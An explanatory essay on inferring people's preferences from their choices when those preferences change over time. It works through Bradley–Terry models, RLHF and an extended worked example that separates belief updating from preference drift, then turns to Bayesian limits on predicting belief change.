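# Inferring preferences from behaviour when people's preferences change over time

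## What a preference model assumes, and how people's choices change

Preference inference is the practice of working out what people want from what they do. Economists have long inferred what consumers want from what they buy, and they call the result "revealed preferences". AI developers now do much the same on a large scale, because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer helpful or a film worth watching. Their usual tool is a preference model, a statistical model fitted to a person's past choices and used to predict or rank what they want. Most such models assume that a person's preferences are fixed. But people change their minds, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes for none, so their past choices may be a poor guide to what they want now. What past choices can reveal about someone whose preferences change, and which of those preferences a system should serve,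 are open questions in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want.

### How a model turns choices into scores

The simplest data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. One reason they work so well, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The developer hopes to use many such choices to recover a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person wants it. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so the model needs an assumption about how they produce choices.

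The most common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors in a tournament, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

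The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, two points to 0.88 and three to 0.95, so the person usually, but not always, picks the option they want more. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores. A model's parameters are identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine them. Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable only up to a constant added to all of them.

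A computer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the model's probability for the option the person picked. −log p is 0.11 for a pick with a predicted probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for one with a predicted probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a preference model assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, that a single number captures everything that matters about an option, and that one comparison doesn't affect another. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The rule that links scores to choices also matters. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected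 people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour in a simple simulated world. The usual rule adds up the rewards earned during each stretch. A rule based on regret, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible decisions, predicted the comparisons better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that suited people better.

Chat assistants are the best-known use of these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a language model with an extra output layer to score each reply. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score highly. Companies also gather feedback from ordinary users by showing two replies side by side or adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though Lambert notes that some companies use the results only to evaluate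 their models. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or product a person sees, treat clicks and viewing as the choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from longer courses of action, such as the routes a driver takes. It normally assumes that the person already acts close to optimally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) regard this assumption as a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) group inverse reinforcement learning with chat assistants and recommenders, because in each case the designer assumes that people roughly maximise some reward and infers that reward from what they do.

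### The static-preference assumption

This family of models usually also assumes that one unchanging reward function lies behind all of a person's choices. This static-preference assumption is easy to miss because the formulas express it only by omitting time from the scores r(A) and r(B).

Designers have sensible reasons for leaving the date out. One person supplies few comparisons, and if the scores never change, a choice from three years ago is as useful for estimating them as one from this morning. A fixed reward function also gives the system a definite target. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning inherited from control engineering the expectation that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the reward function can change, the best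 behaviour under a person's earlier reward function may not be the best under a later one, and "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning. Changing preferences are also hard to model. Dietrich (2012), in *Modelling Change in Individual Characteristics*, observes that economic models typically ignore changes of taste partly for simplicity and partly because it is unclear how to include them.

The assumption may do little harm over short periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it reasonable when a system deals with someone only briefly and the wider social setting makes no difference. A model that ranks two summaries of the same document doesn't need to account for its user's moral development. But the assumption can cause problems for an assistant that keeps one person's history for years, as an invented example shows.

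Ana is a voter who repeatedly chooses, in surveys and at the ballot box, between cheaper food (A) and stricter farm-animal welfare rules (B). Her chance of choosing B is the logistic function of

w × s − c

where w is the weight she puts on animals, s is her credence that chickens suffer, and c is the cost of the rules to her, measured on the same scale. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the difference between the two scores has a simple inner structure. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted something similar to real people when they asked who should receive a scarce kidney and estimated how much weight each participant gave to such things as the patients' dependents and the years of life to be gained.

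At first Ana has w = 4, s = 0.3 and c = 2, so the difference is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 and her chance of choosing B is 0.31. A year later the difference is +1.2 and her chance is 0.77. A developer who assumes her preferences are static, and has equally many choices from each period, will fit one model to all of them and estimate her chance of choosing B as 0.54.

That figure is wrong for both periods. It implies that Ana preferred B in the first period, when she chose A more than two times in three, and that she was nearly undecided in the second, when she chose B more than three times in four. The static model's average −log p, which is the quantity the computer minimises, is 0.690. Tossing a coin would score 0.693, and two separate models, one for each period, would average 0.580. More data of the same kind would not help, because ten times as many choices, half from each period, would only reduce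 the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.54.

### Five reasons for choosing differently

Ana's choices alone do not show what happened to her between the two dates. Carroll and colleagues combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which is enough for their mathematics. But when deciding how a system should respond to a change in someone's choices, it helps to distinguish five possible reasons for it: noise, a changed context, belief updating, discovery of what the person wanted all along, and preference drift.

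Noise is variation in a person's choices that doesn't reflect anything they would endorse. For example, a tired shopper takes the wrong yoghurt from the shelf, or a hurried survey respondent ticks "agree" on a question about fuel tax and "disagree" a week later, without having thought about it in between. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some noise, so even when w, s and c are fixed, Ana picks B 31% of the time. Keswani and colleagues say that answers altered by fatigue or wandering attention should not affect what an AI system learns. Averaging over many answers is the natural way to reduce noise, but it produced the useless 0.54 in a case where the change was not noise.

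People's choices also change with context, and tend to change back when the context does. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review a large body of evidence that hunger alters people's patience and attitude to risk, and that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor tells them the share of patients who survive than when the doctor tells them the share who die. So someone shopping before lunch buys snacks they wouldn't buy an hour later. A voter may back a health programme when the ballot describes the lives it will save, but reject the same programme when the ballot describes the deaths it will fail to prevent. A model can account for these effects if somebody has recorded the context, but nobody has recorded how hungry people were when they chose.

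Belief updating is a change in credences in response to evidence or argument, and it can change choices while preferences stay fixed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone buys fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they lose that belief, they may well stop buying it, though they want healthy teeth as much as before. Similarly, a voter who has always wanted clean air might start to support a congestion charge after reading that one cut pollution in another city. In Ana's case, belief updating would change s, her credence that chickens suffer, but not w.

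Discovery looks similar from outside, but the person is learning about themselves. A man who has ordered tea all his life tries coffee at a friend's house and finds that he likes it better, as he would have at any time in the past twenty years. A woman who has always voted on taxes hears her first serious debate about prison conditions and realises that she cares a great deal about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a model of discovery in which the person has true preferences throughout but does not know them at first, and the system can aim at them. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, adds a related case, in which a possibility that nobody had foreseen comes to light and the person has to form a view of it. Kanwal and Tran, however, argue that people often construct their preferences while choosing or answering. If they are right, the woman may have had no earlier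 preference about prisons to discover.

The remaining kind of change is preference drift, a change over time in what a person wants while their factual beliefs stay the same. Dietrich's example is a taste for Mozart that changes through listening to Mozart. A political example might be a man who moves from a city to a village and over the years comes to care more about farmland and less about new housing, while his view of how the planning rules affect each stays the same. Drift can be deliberate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people take up an art form to appreciate it better. For Ana, drift would mean a rise in w.

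Some economists have denied that drift happens, or at least that it is needed to explain behaviour. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, can account even for addiction, advertising and fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments against this view. Children's favourite activities change as they grow up, and it would be odd to say that only their beliefs about those activities have changed. Self-restraint also makes little sense unless people can expect their own motives to change and plan for it. These arguments seem stronger than the economists', since a clever enough story about stable preferences can fit nearly any behaviour without being true. The dispute affects which preferences a system should follow. If every lasting change came from information, a system could keep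 a refined version of the static-preference assumption and aim at what the person would want if fully informed. But if some changes are drift, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and people disagree about which a system should follow.

### Why contested questions are the hard case

Ana's first credence that chickens suffer is 0.3, so she doubts it but has not ruled it out. She may therefore be a non-dogmatic reasoner, someone who gives every live view on a question some credence and revises that credence in response to reasons. The static-preference assumption suits dogmatists well, because their answers one year are a good guide to their answers the next. It fails for Ana, and if she changed her answers by weighing reasons, it fails because of a habit most people would consider good.

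When a question has an agreed answer, an outsider can judge whether a person's change of preference was an improvement. Dental trials can show whether the shopper who gave up fluoride had learned something or believed a false rumour, and a system that tracked the shopper's beliefs could use those trials to tell the difference. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better. Most moral, political and philosophical questions are more like the one about poems, though their answers matter far more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that preference labels, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

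Ana's preference is hard to check for two reasons. Whether chickens suffer is a factual question, and evidence about their brains and behaviour bears on it, but people disagree about how far such evidence can settle what another creature feels. How much that suffering should weigh against the price of food is a moral question, and we don't know what checking an answer to it would even involve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs can be judged by whether they are true, while preferences arguably have no such standard. So when Ana moves from 0.31 to 0.77, nobody can look up whether the move was right. An observer who wants to know whether she learned something, tired of the survey or gave in to a persuasive advertisement has to look at how the change came about or whether it lasted.

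## What past choices can show about why a person changed

Suppose Ana has made so many choices in each period that chance cannot explain the move from 0.31 to 0.77, and that the cost of the welfare rules to her has stayed at 2. Then w × s, the weight she puts on animals times her credence that chickens suffer, has risen from 1.2 to 3.2. She may have learned something, since her credence rising from 0.3 to 0.8 while her weight stayed at 4 would give this result. But her preferences may instead have drifted without her learning anything, since her weight rising from 4 to 10.67 while her credence stayed at 0.3 would give the same result. Both explanations give her the same 0.77 chance on every choice in the second period, so a million more choices between cheaper food and stricter rules would identify only the product w × s and would not favour either explanation.

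### Where the two accounts of Ana come apart

Her choices do set some limits. A credence cannot exceed 1, so her weight in the second period is at least 3.2. If the weight never changed, it was also at least 3.2 in the first period, and her credence then was at most 1.2 / 3.2, or 0.375. If she had sincerely told an interviewer in the first period that chickens were as likely to suffer as not, her credence would have been 0.5, and learning alone could not explain her change.

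The accounts also make different predictions about cases Ana has not met yet. Suppose a large study finds strong evidence that chickens don't suffer, and her credence falls to 0.1. With a weight of 4, the difference between her scores becomes 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and she picks the welfare rules 17% of the time. With a weight of 10.67, the difference is −0.93, and she picks them 28% of the time. Distinguishing 17% from 28% at the error rates researchers usually accept takes about eighty choices, which is a lot for one voter to make on one question.

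That comparison depends on knowing where Ana's credence ended up. An observer who knows only how strong the study was should make a different prediction. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A study that lowers a credence of 0.3 to 0.1 divides the odds by about 3.9, so it would lower a credence of 0.8 only to 0.51. Ana would now pick the rules 51% of the time if she had learned and still 28% of the time if she had drifted, so the rate is higher if she learned, whereas in the earlier comparison it was lower.

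Changes in the price of food alter c, which the formula subtracts from w × s. They can therefore help an observer measure w × s, but not w or s separately.

### How much learning alone can explain

Economists have studied a general version of this problem by asking which histories of choice could come from someone with fixed preferences who revises their credences by Bayes' rule. The answer depends heavily on what the observer knows about the person's evidence. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016), a laboratory participant sees signals and reports which possibility seems most likely. If nothing restricts what participants may believe about how the experiment works, any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule, including behaviour that psychologists usually count as error, such as overconfidence or clinging to an old belief. A participant who grows surer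 of a claim after hearing evidence against it might suspect the experimenter of choosing the evidence to mislead. When the experiment generates the information in front of participants, they have less room for their own theories about where it came from, and the experimenter can again detect violations of Bayes' rule.

Nobody controls Ana's evidence in that way. An observer who knows what a person wants can still rule out some explanations for their choices, and *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) works out how many. In one of its examples, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. The finished project returns 4 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Investing once and then pulling out loses 1 whatever the conditions, while never investing loses nothing. Good news before the first round and bad news after it would completely explain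 why an executive pulled out, even though the choice looks incompetent.

In another example, a firm must choose between two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can wait for more information, but waiting multiplies its payoff by a factor δ, which is less than 1. Choosing by coin toss today gives an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, and waiting gives at most 5δ, so no information could justify waiting if δ is below 0.8.

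De Oliveira and Lamba turn this reasoning into a theorem about which sequences of choices no starting beliefs and evidence could justify. These are exactly the sequences for which a single rule for choosing differently would leave the person better off in every state of the world, and no worse off along any other sequence. The rule cannot depend on later choices. "Toss a coin instead of waiting" is such a rule when δ is below 0.8. "Never start investing" is not, because it would also make the executive miss a gain of 2 when conditions are good and the news stays good.

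Data on many firms rule out more explanations. If a share q of them pull out and lose 1, and the rest succeed and gain 2, the average gain is 2 − 3q. This is negative once q passes two-thirds, and firms facing those odds would have done better never to start. So if more than two-thirds of similar firms pull out, either they do not follow Bayes' rule or the analyst has their payoffs wrong. An analyst who assumes that firms follow Bayes' rule can also infer their preferences from their choices. If one firm waits, δ must be at least 0.8, and if 90% of firms wait, δ must be at least 0.95. Ana's choices set a lower bound on her weight in much the same way.

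The method works only if the observer already knows the payoffs, apart from a few numbers such as δ, and assumes that the payoffs stay fixed. In Ana's case, both the payoffs and whether they stayed fixed are in question.

Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning*, assume much less about preferences and rely instead on several people learning from the same evidence. Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben follow the same public debate about chickens, and each backs the welfare rules once their shared credence passes a personal threshold. If Ana's threshold is lower, she may back the rules when Ben does not, but never the reverse. So if Ana alone backs them in January and Ben alone backs them in June, no combination of shared beliefs and fixed preferences can explain their choices. Only a swap of this kind, between two people on two dates, can refute the model.

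Deb and Renou apply the test to two employers who read the same six job applications, three from men and three from women. Employer 1 invites a man whom Employer 2 rejects, and Employer 2 invites a woman whom Employer 1 rejects. The decisions fail the test when taken together, but the decisions about men and the decisions about women each pass separately. This suggests that at least one employer holds men and women to different standards. An analyst could split the data by year instead. If two voters' choices passed the test within each year but failed it when the years were combined, at least one voter's preferences had probably changed.

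The test requires shared evidence, however, and Ana and Ben probably read different newspapers. Deb and Renou show that if people may receive private evidence of any kind, every possible record fits, even when everyone has the same preferences. The test can still rule out some records if the truth doesn't change and everyone's private evidence always points in the same direction, differing only in strength. The test also treats every choice as deliberate. If Ana and Ben chose noisily, as in the Bradley–Terry model, with unchanging chances of 0.31 and 0.5, they would swap sides in about 11% of all pairs of dates.

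Much richer data could reveal something about the hidden evidence itself. Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2023), in *Subjective information choice processes*, prove that choices can identify the limits on what a person is able to learn or pay attention to, except for differences that don't affect how useful the available information is. Deb and Renou point out that decision theorists who prove such results typically assume the analyst sees what the person would choose in every possible situation, but nobody has such data for a voter.

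### Preferences and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption, made so far, that the person chooses sensibly given their beliefs. It describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only behaviour has to infer both. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. More observation cannot help, because this is true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Acting on a guess is also risky, because for any course of action, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

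Scientists who have several explanations for the same evidence usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest does not help here. One of the shortest programs describes a person who wants nothing and simply behaves as they do. Another describes a person who wants exactly what they do at each moment and never errs. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans so perversely that they always fail to get it. For example, Ana might detest chickens and reliably vote against her own wishes.

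The result about opposites holds in any programming language that makes it easy to flip a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, but they call this a conjecture and support it only with qualitative arguments. Even without the conjecture, a tie between opposite explanations leaves the observer with no reason to prefer one. When a person's choices change, a mistake is another possible explanation. Ana may have wanted the rules all along and misread the ballot paper in the first year.

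People work out each other's preferences every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what a person is likely to want and which errors are common. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone cannot supply them. The Bradley–Terry model makes one such assumption, that Ana's errors are random and not systematic.

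Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that a record of someone's life, however long it is, may not be enough to identify which action would suit them best. This holds even if an assistant keeps their diary, messages and purchases for decades. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive with the same probabilities, but a different action would suit the person best in each. A procedure that reads only the archive behaves identically in both, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. In their example, someone is deciding whether to join a church, and warm accounts of a shared meal fit both a wish to join and a wish to stay outside.

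That proof covers only cases where nothing in the archive separates the two worlds, and real diaries are full of remarks that would. An archive that holds only Ana's votes, however, is such a case. After the chicken study, Ana would narrowly favour the rules if she had learned and oppose them if she had drifted, but we can't tell from her earlier votes which had happened.

### What economists recover from purchases and work histories

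Economists test for stable preferences by looking for contradictions in what people buy. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have bought a second for less, and later buys the second when it could have bought the first for less, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. *Prices versus preferences* (Adams, Blundell and colleagues, 2015) calculates the smallest change in tastes that would explain such contradictions. It gives the household a fixed utility function and adds a term for one good that can shift from year to year. Among the shifts that would explain the purchases at the prices the household faced, it selects those with the smallest sum of squares.

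The method's weakness is that it nearly always finds a change in taste that fits the data. Adams and colleagues prove that if a household buys a different amount of a good, such as tobacco, in each period, changes in its taste for that good alone can explain any record of prices and purchases. Unrestricted evidence could similarly explain any behaviour in the laboratory. The data can therefore show that stable tastes cannot explain the purchases, and the smallest change in taste that could, but they can never refute the idea that tastes changed.

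Adams and colleagues applied the method to British spending on tobacco between 1980 and 2000, when its relative price rose sharply. They followed the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980. Prices alone could not explain any group's behaviour. More educated people had moved further away from tobacco than less educated ones, and the gap was statistically significant among light and moderate smokers but not among heavy smokers. The survey visited different households each time, so the analysis assumes that people kept their rank within their education group, from lightest smoker to heaviest.

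Even so, a change of taste in this sense need not be preference drift. In surveys that Adams and colleagues cite, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8% in 1984 to 80.6% in 1996. The 1984 figure is doubtful, because the paper also gives 39.8% for the less educated and 45.2% for the more educated, but belief rose steeply whichever figures are used. If a smoker cares about his heart as much as ever but has just learned that cigarettes harm it, his purchases will look like those of a man who now likes tobacco less. The method recovers something like Ana's w × s. Adams and colleagues suggest that information and taste are linked here, but leave a formal test to later work.

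People who have done something before are more likely to do it again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons. Doing it may have changed them, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or they may have been more inclined to do it all along, in which case their past behaviour is only evidence of a lasting difference between them and other people.

Heckman pictures each person drawing balls from an urn, where a red ball means that they do the thing in question. If people's urns hold different mixtures that never change, past draws predict future draws without affecting them. If every red draw adds more red balls, doing the thing once makes a person more likely to do it again. If someone swaps some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever its colour, old draws slowly lose their value as evidence. This last case is a fair picture of someone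 whose preferences drift for reasons unrelated to their own choices.

Telling these urns apart takes repeated records of the same people. Heckman used such records to study employment among married women. Estimates that controlled poorly for lasting differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work on present work. With better controls, past work still had a considerable effect for women past their childbearing years, but only a weak one for younger women. The unmeasured differences between women also faded with time, as they would if urns were swapped at random. An analyst who ignored such differences between viewers in a recommender's logs might conclude that old recommendations had formed tastes that the viewers already had.

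### What would separate the accounts, and what it costs

An analyst can try to tell learning from drift by asking Ana, each time she chooses, how likely she thinks it is that chickens suffer. If she answers 0.8 in the second period, her weight is 3.2 / 0.8 = 4 and she has learned. If she answers 0.3, it is 10.67 and she has drifted. But the result is sensitive to small errors in her answer. If her credence is really 0.8 and she says 0.6, her weight appears to be 5.33, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that it has risen by a third. She may also adjust the credence she reports to fit the vote she has just cast, which would make drift look like learning.

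An interviewer can estimate the weight without asking for a credence by telling Ana to choose as if chickens certainly suffer, which sets s to 1. With a weight of 4 she picks the rules 88% of the time, and with a weight of 10.67 she almost always does. If she instead supposes that chickens feel nothing, her choices no longer depend on the weight, so they reveal c. This method assumes that people choose under a supposition as they would if they believed it. Someone who has never taken the suffering of chickens seriously may not know what she would do if she did. It seems best to use suppositions and belief questions together, because each can check the other. If Ana reports a credence of 0.8 but picks the rules thirty times out of thirty when she supposes that chickens suffer, at least one set of answers is unreliable.

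Real evidence can replace a supposition if the researcher controls the evidence, a condition that Shmaya and Yariv identified in the laboratory. A researcher could show a report on chicken brains to randomly chosen voters and not to others. But the researcher would need to know how strong readers considered the evidence, and would have to assume that it changed s but not w. This assumption is plausible for a dry report, but much less so for a film shot inside a battery farm.

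Ana could also say why she changed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research that gives reasons to be careful with such testimony. In one study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other research found that the order of questions can alter how people describe their own values. So a stated reason may be as unstable as the choice it explains.

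When an archive stores reasons, it also matters who wrote them. Alpay and Alpay asked a small language model 32 yes-or-no questions about invented archives, such as whether the owner had authorised something. They asked each question twice, with the answer options in opposite orders. With every record labelled by source, the model got 45 of the 64 answers right. When they added five copies of a false summary, labelled as machine-written, it got only 32 right, no better than guessing. Removing the summaries before the model read the archive kept the score at 45. The model was tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but an assistant's guess about why Ana changed could be mistaken for her own reason in the same way.

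Researchers in reinforcement learning separate wants from beliefs by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, their regret rule recovers a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The usual rule, which adds up the rewards in each clip, can fail. For example, adding a constant to every reward makes no difference when people compare clips of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. A robot that hurries to its goal because it loses a point for every step would avoid the goal for ever if it gained a point for every step instead. However, the regret rule assumes that people recognise the best behaviour.

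*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how the regret rule can mistake a person's false belief for a preference. Someone watching a robot look for treasure may prefer a clip in which it steps left because they wrongly believe that the left edge of the map wraps round to a spot near the treasure. A system that knows the map and uses the regret rule would conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's method adds to each clip's rewards a separate number for how promising the person thinks the clip's final position is, so the mistaken belief changes that number and not the reward function. They tested the method on two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed that the map wrapped round. From either person's choices, it recovered the shared goal to within about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, using some 15,000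 comparisons. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because the person's beliefs about what would follow cancelled out.

Fifteen thousand comparisons is a lot for a map of 25 squares. The proof also assumes the person believes that nothing in a clip affects the long-run future, which is a poor fit for a vote on a permanent law. The more basic problem in Ana's case is that the method separates goals from beliefs about what will happen next, but her credence that chickens suffer is about what is already happening inside the chicken. That credence would end up in the reward function along with the weight she gives to animals, so the method still couldn't distinguish learning from drift.

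A simpler option is to assume that preferences change slowly. If Ana's weight started at 4 and can change by at most 10% in a year, it is now no more than 4.4. Her credence must then have risen from 0.3 to at least 0.73, so she changed mostly by learning. Adams and colleagues do something similar when they look for the smallest change in taste that fits. The assumption is reasonable for most people on most questions, but it largely determines whether the analyst attributes the change to learning or to preferences. An analyst who assumed instead that Ana's credence could change by at most 10% would conclude from the same votes that her weight had more than doubled. A rational person's credences are constrained too, but strong evidence can still change them a lot at once. Preferences can also change in an afternoon. If Ana came to care about animals while visiting a slaughterhouse, an analyst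 who assumes that preferences change slowly would wrongly conclude that she had learned a fact about chickens.

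## How open-minded people revise their beliefs, and what a model can predict about it

An analyst who knows how a reasonable person changes her mind can rule out some accounts of Ana's past and make some predictions about her future. The standard account of reasonable belief change is Bayes' rule, which covers only credences. Suppose for now, then, that the weight Ana puts on animals stays at 4 and the cost of the welfare rules stays at 2, and only her credence that chickens suffer can change.

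### What it takes to move a credence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ana's credence that chickens suffer rose from 0.3 to 0.8, so her odds rose from 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, to 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. If she updated by Bayes' rule, her evidence was about 9.3 times likelier if chickens suffer than if they don't, since 4 / 0.43 is about 9.3. One striking study might be that strong, and so might two independent studies with ratios of about 3 each, because the ratios multiply.

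A credence of 0 gives odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio. A credence of 1 gives infinite odds, which no such ratio can reduce. So evidence can't change the mind of someone who is certain either way. But someone who starts with a credence of one in a million can reach 0.5 after seeing evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A non-dogmatic reasoner therefore has to give every live view some credence, however small.

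The same arithmetic applies to an analyst observing Ana. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that her probability of choosing the welfare rules jumped from 0.31 to 0.77 at New Year, and she then chooses the rules in 15 of her next 20 choices. Each choice of the rules is about 2.5 times as likely if she has changed, and each choice of cheaper food is a third as likely. Together, the 20 choices are about 3,500 times as likely if she has changed, which raises the analyst's probability of a change from 1% to 97%. An analyst who uses a static preference model in effect gives the change a probability of zero, which no number of choices can raise.

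*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) describes how such a learner goes wrong. Suppose a modeller assumes that every voter backs the rules either 80% or 20% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. A voter then backs the rules 60 times out of 100. That record is over a trillion times more likely for an 80% supporter than for a 20% supporter, so the modeller becomes almost certain that the voter is an 80% supporter and keeps predicting 80%. More data at 60% only makes the modeller more certain, because he attributes the difference between 60% and 80% to chance, however large the sample.

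### Why the direction is unpredictable

Suppose Ana's credence that chickens suffer is still 0.3 when she hears that a research team will soon report on whether chickens show signs of suffering. She thinks the report will be positive with probability 0.8 if chickens suffer and 0.2 if they don't, so her probability for a positive report is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. A positive report would raise her credence to 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, and a negative one would lower it to 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.10. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each report, is 0.30, her starting credence.

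The result holds for any evidence. The credence Ana would have after a given report, multiplied by the probability of that report, is the probability that the report appears and the claim is true. Adding these products over all possible reports gives the probability that the claim is true, which is her present credence. A Bayesian's expected future credence therefore equals her present one, and mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If Ana expected the evidence to raise her credence on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

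A model may therefore predict how much an ideal reasoner's view will move, but not in which direction. It can also put an upper bound on the probability of a large move. By her own estimate, Ana's chance of ever reaching 0.8 is at most 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, because a higher chance would raise the average of her possible future beliefs above 0.3.

These limits apply to Ana and to anyone who knows no more than she does. A member of the research team who has seen a positive result can predict that her credence will rise. Someone who knows only that chickens suffer can also expect a rise, because her expected credence after the report is 0.52 if chickens do suffer. On questions with agreed answers, such as whether fluoride prevents cavities, a modeller can likewise expect people who are wrong to move towards the truth, but nobody has this advantage in knowledge on the question of how much a chicken's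 suffering matters.

The choices that a preference model predicts can have a slight trend even when credences have none. Ana's expected difference in scores after the report is still −0.8, but because the logistic function is curved, her chance of choosing the rules averages 0.34 over the two possible reports, compared with 0.31 now. A large trend in one direction across many people needs another explanation. The analyst may know something these people don't, or they may not be updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

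### Whether to trust one's future opinion

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related norm, the reflection principle. Under this principle, your present credence in a claim should be r on the supposition that your future credence in it will be r. If Ana found out that her credence would be 0.8 next year, she should move to 0.8 today. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. If Ana stayed at 0.3, she would sell a ticket today for 30p that pays £1 if chickens suffer. Next year she would buy it back for 80p, losing 50p whether or not chickens suffer.

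Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In David Christensen's example, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, but that is no reason to believe it now. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you ate. Because you have spaghetti one night in ten, your later credence that you ate it tonight will be only 0.1, but you should be nearly certain of it now. Briggs's own example is closer to moral and political change. An agnostic is considering a doctorate in a department where everyone thinks people may choose what to believe. If she goes, she expects to leave 90% sure that God exists. Whether that should sway her today depends on whether the department would teach her to notice evidence she has missed or would lower her standards.

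Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would unbalance him, and defended a more general principle without the betting argument. Briggs keeps the original principle for people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Everyone else should subtract a correction, so that

present credence, supposing a future credence of r = r − D

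where D is how far the person expects a future credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. In one example, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will believe whatever he tells you. If he is only guessing, he will be right half the time. Supposing that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should now be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05. As for the betting argument, Briggs holds that the sure loss comes from doubting one's future judgement, which is different from having inconsistent beliefs.

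Briggs's correction seems right, and it limits what a developer can do with an accurate forecast. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ana will be at 0.8 next year. If she gets there by reading sound studies, D is close to zero and the forecast gives her a reason to move now. If a series of clever advertisements persuades her instead, D may be as much as 0.5 and the forecast gives her no such reason. A developer can't estimate D from a model fitted only to her choices.

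### Testing whether beliefs move too much

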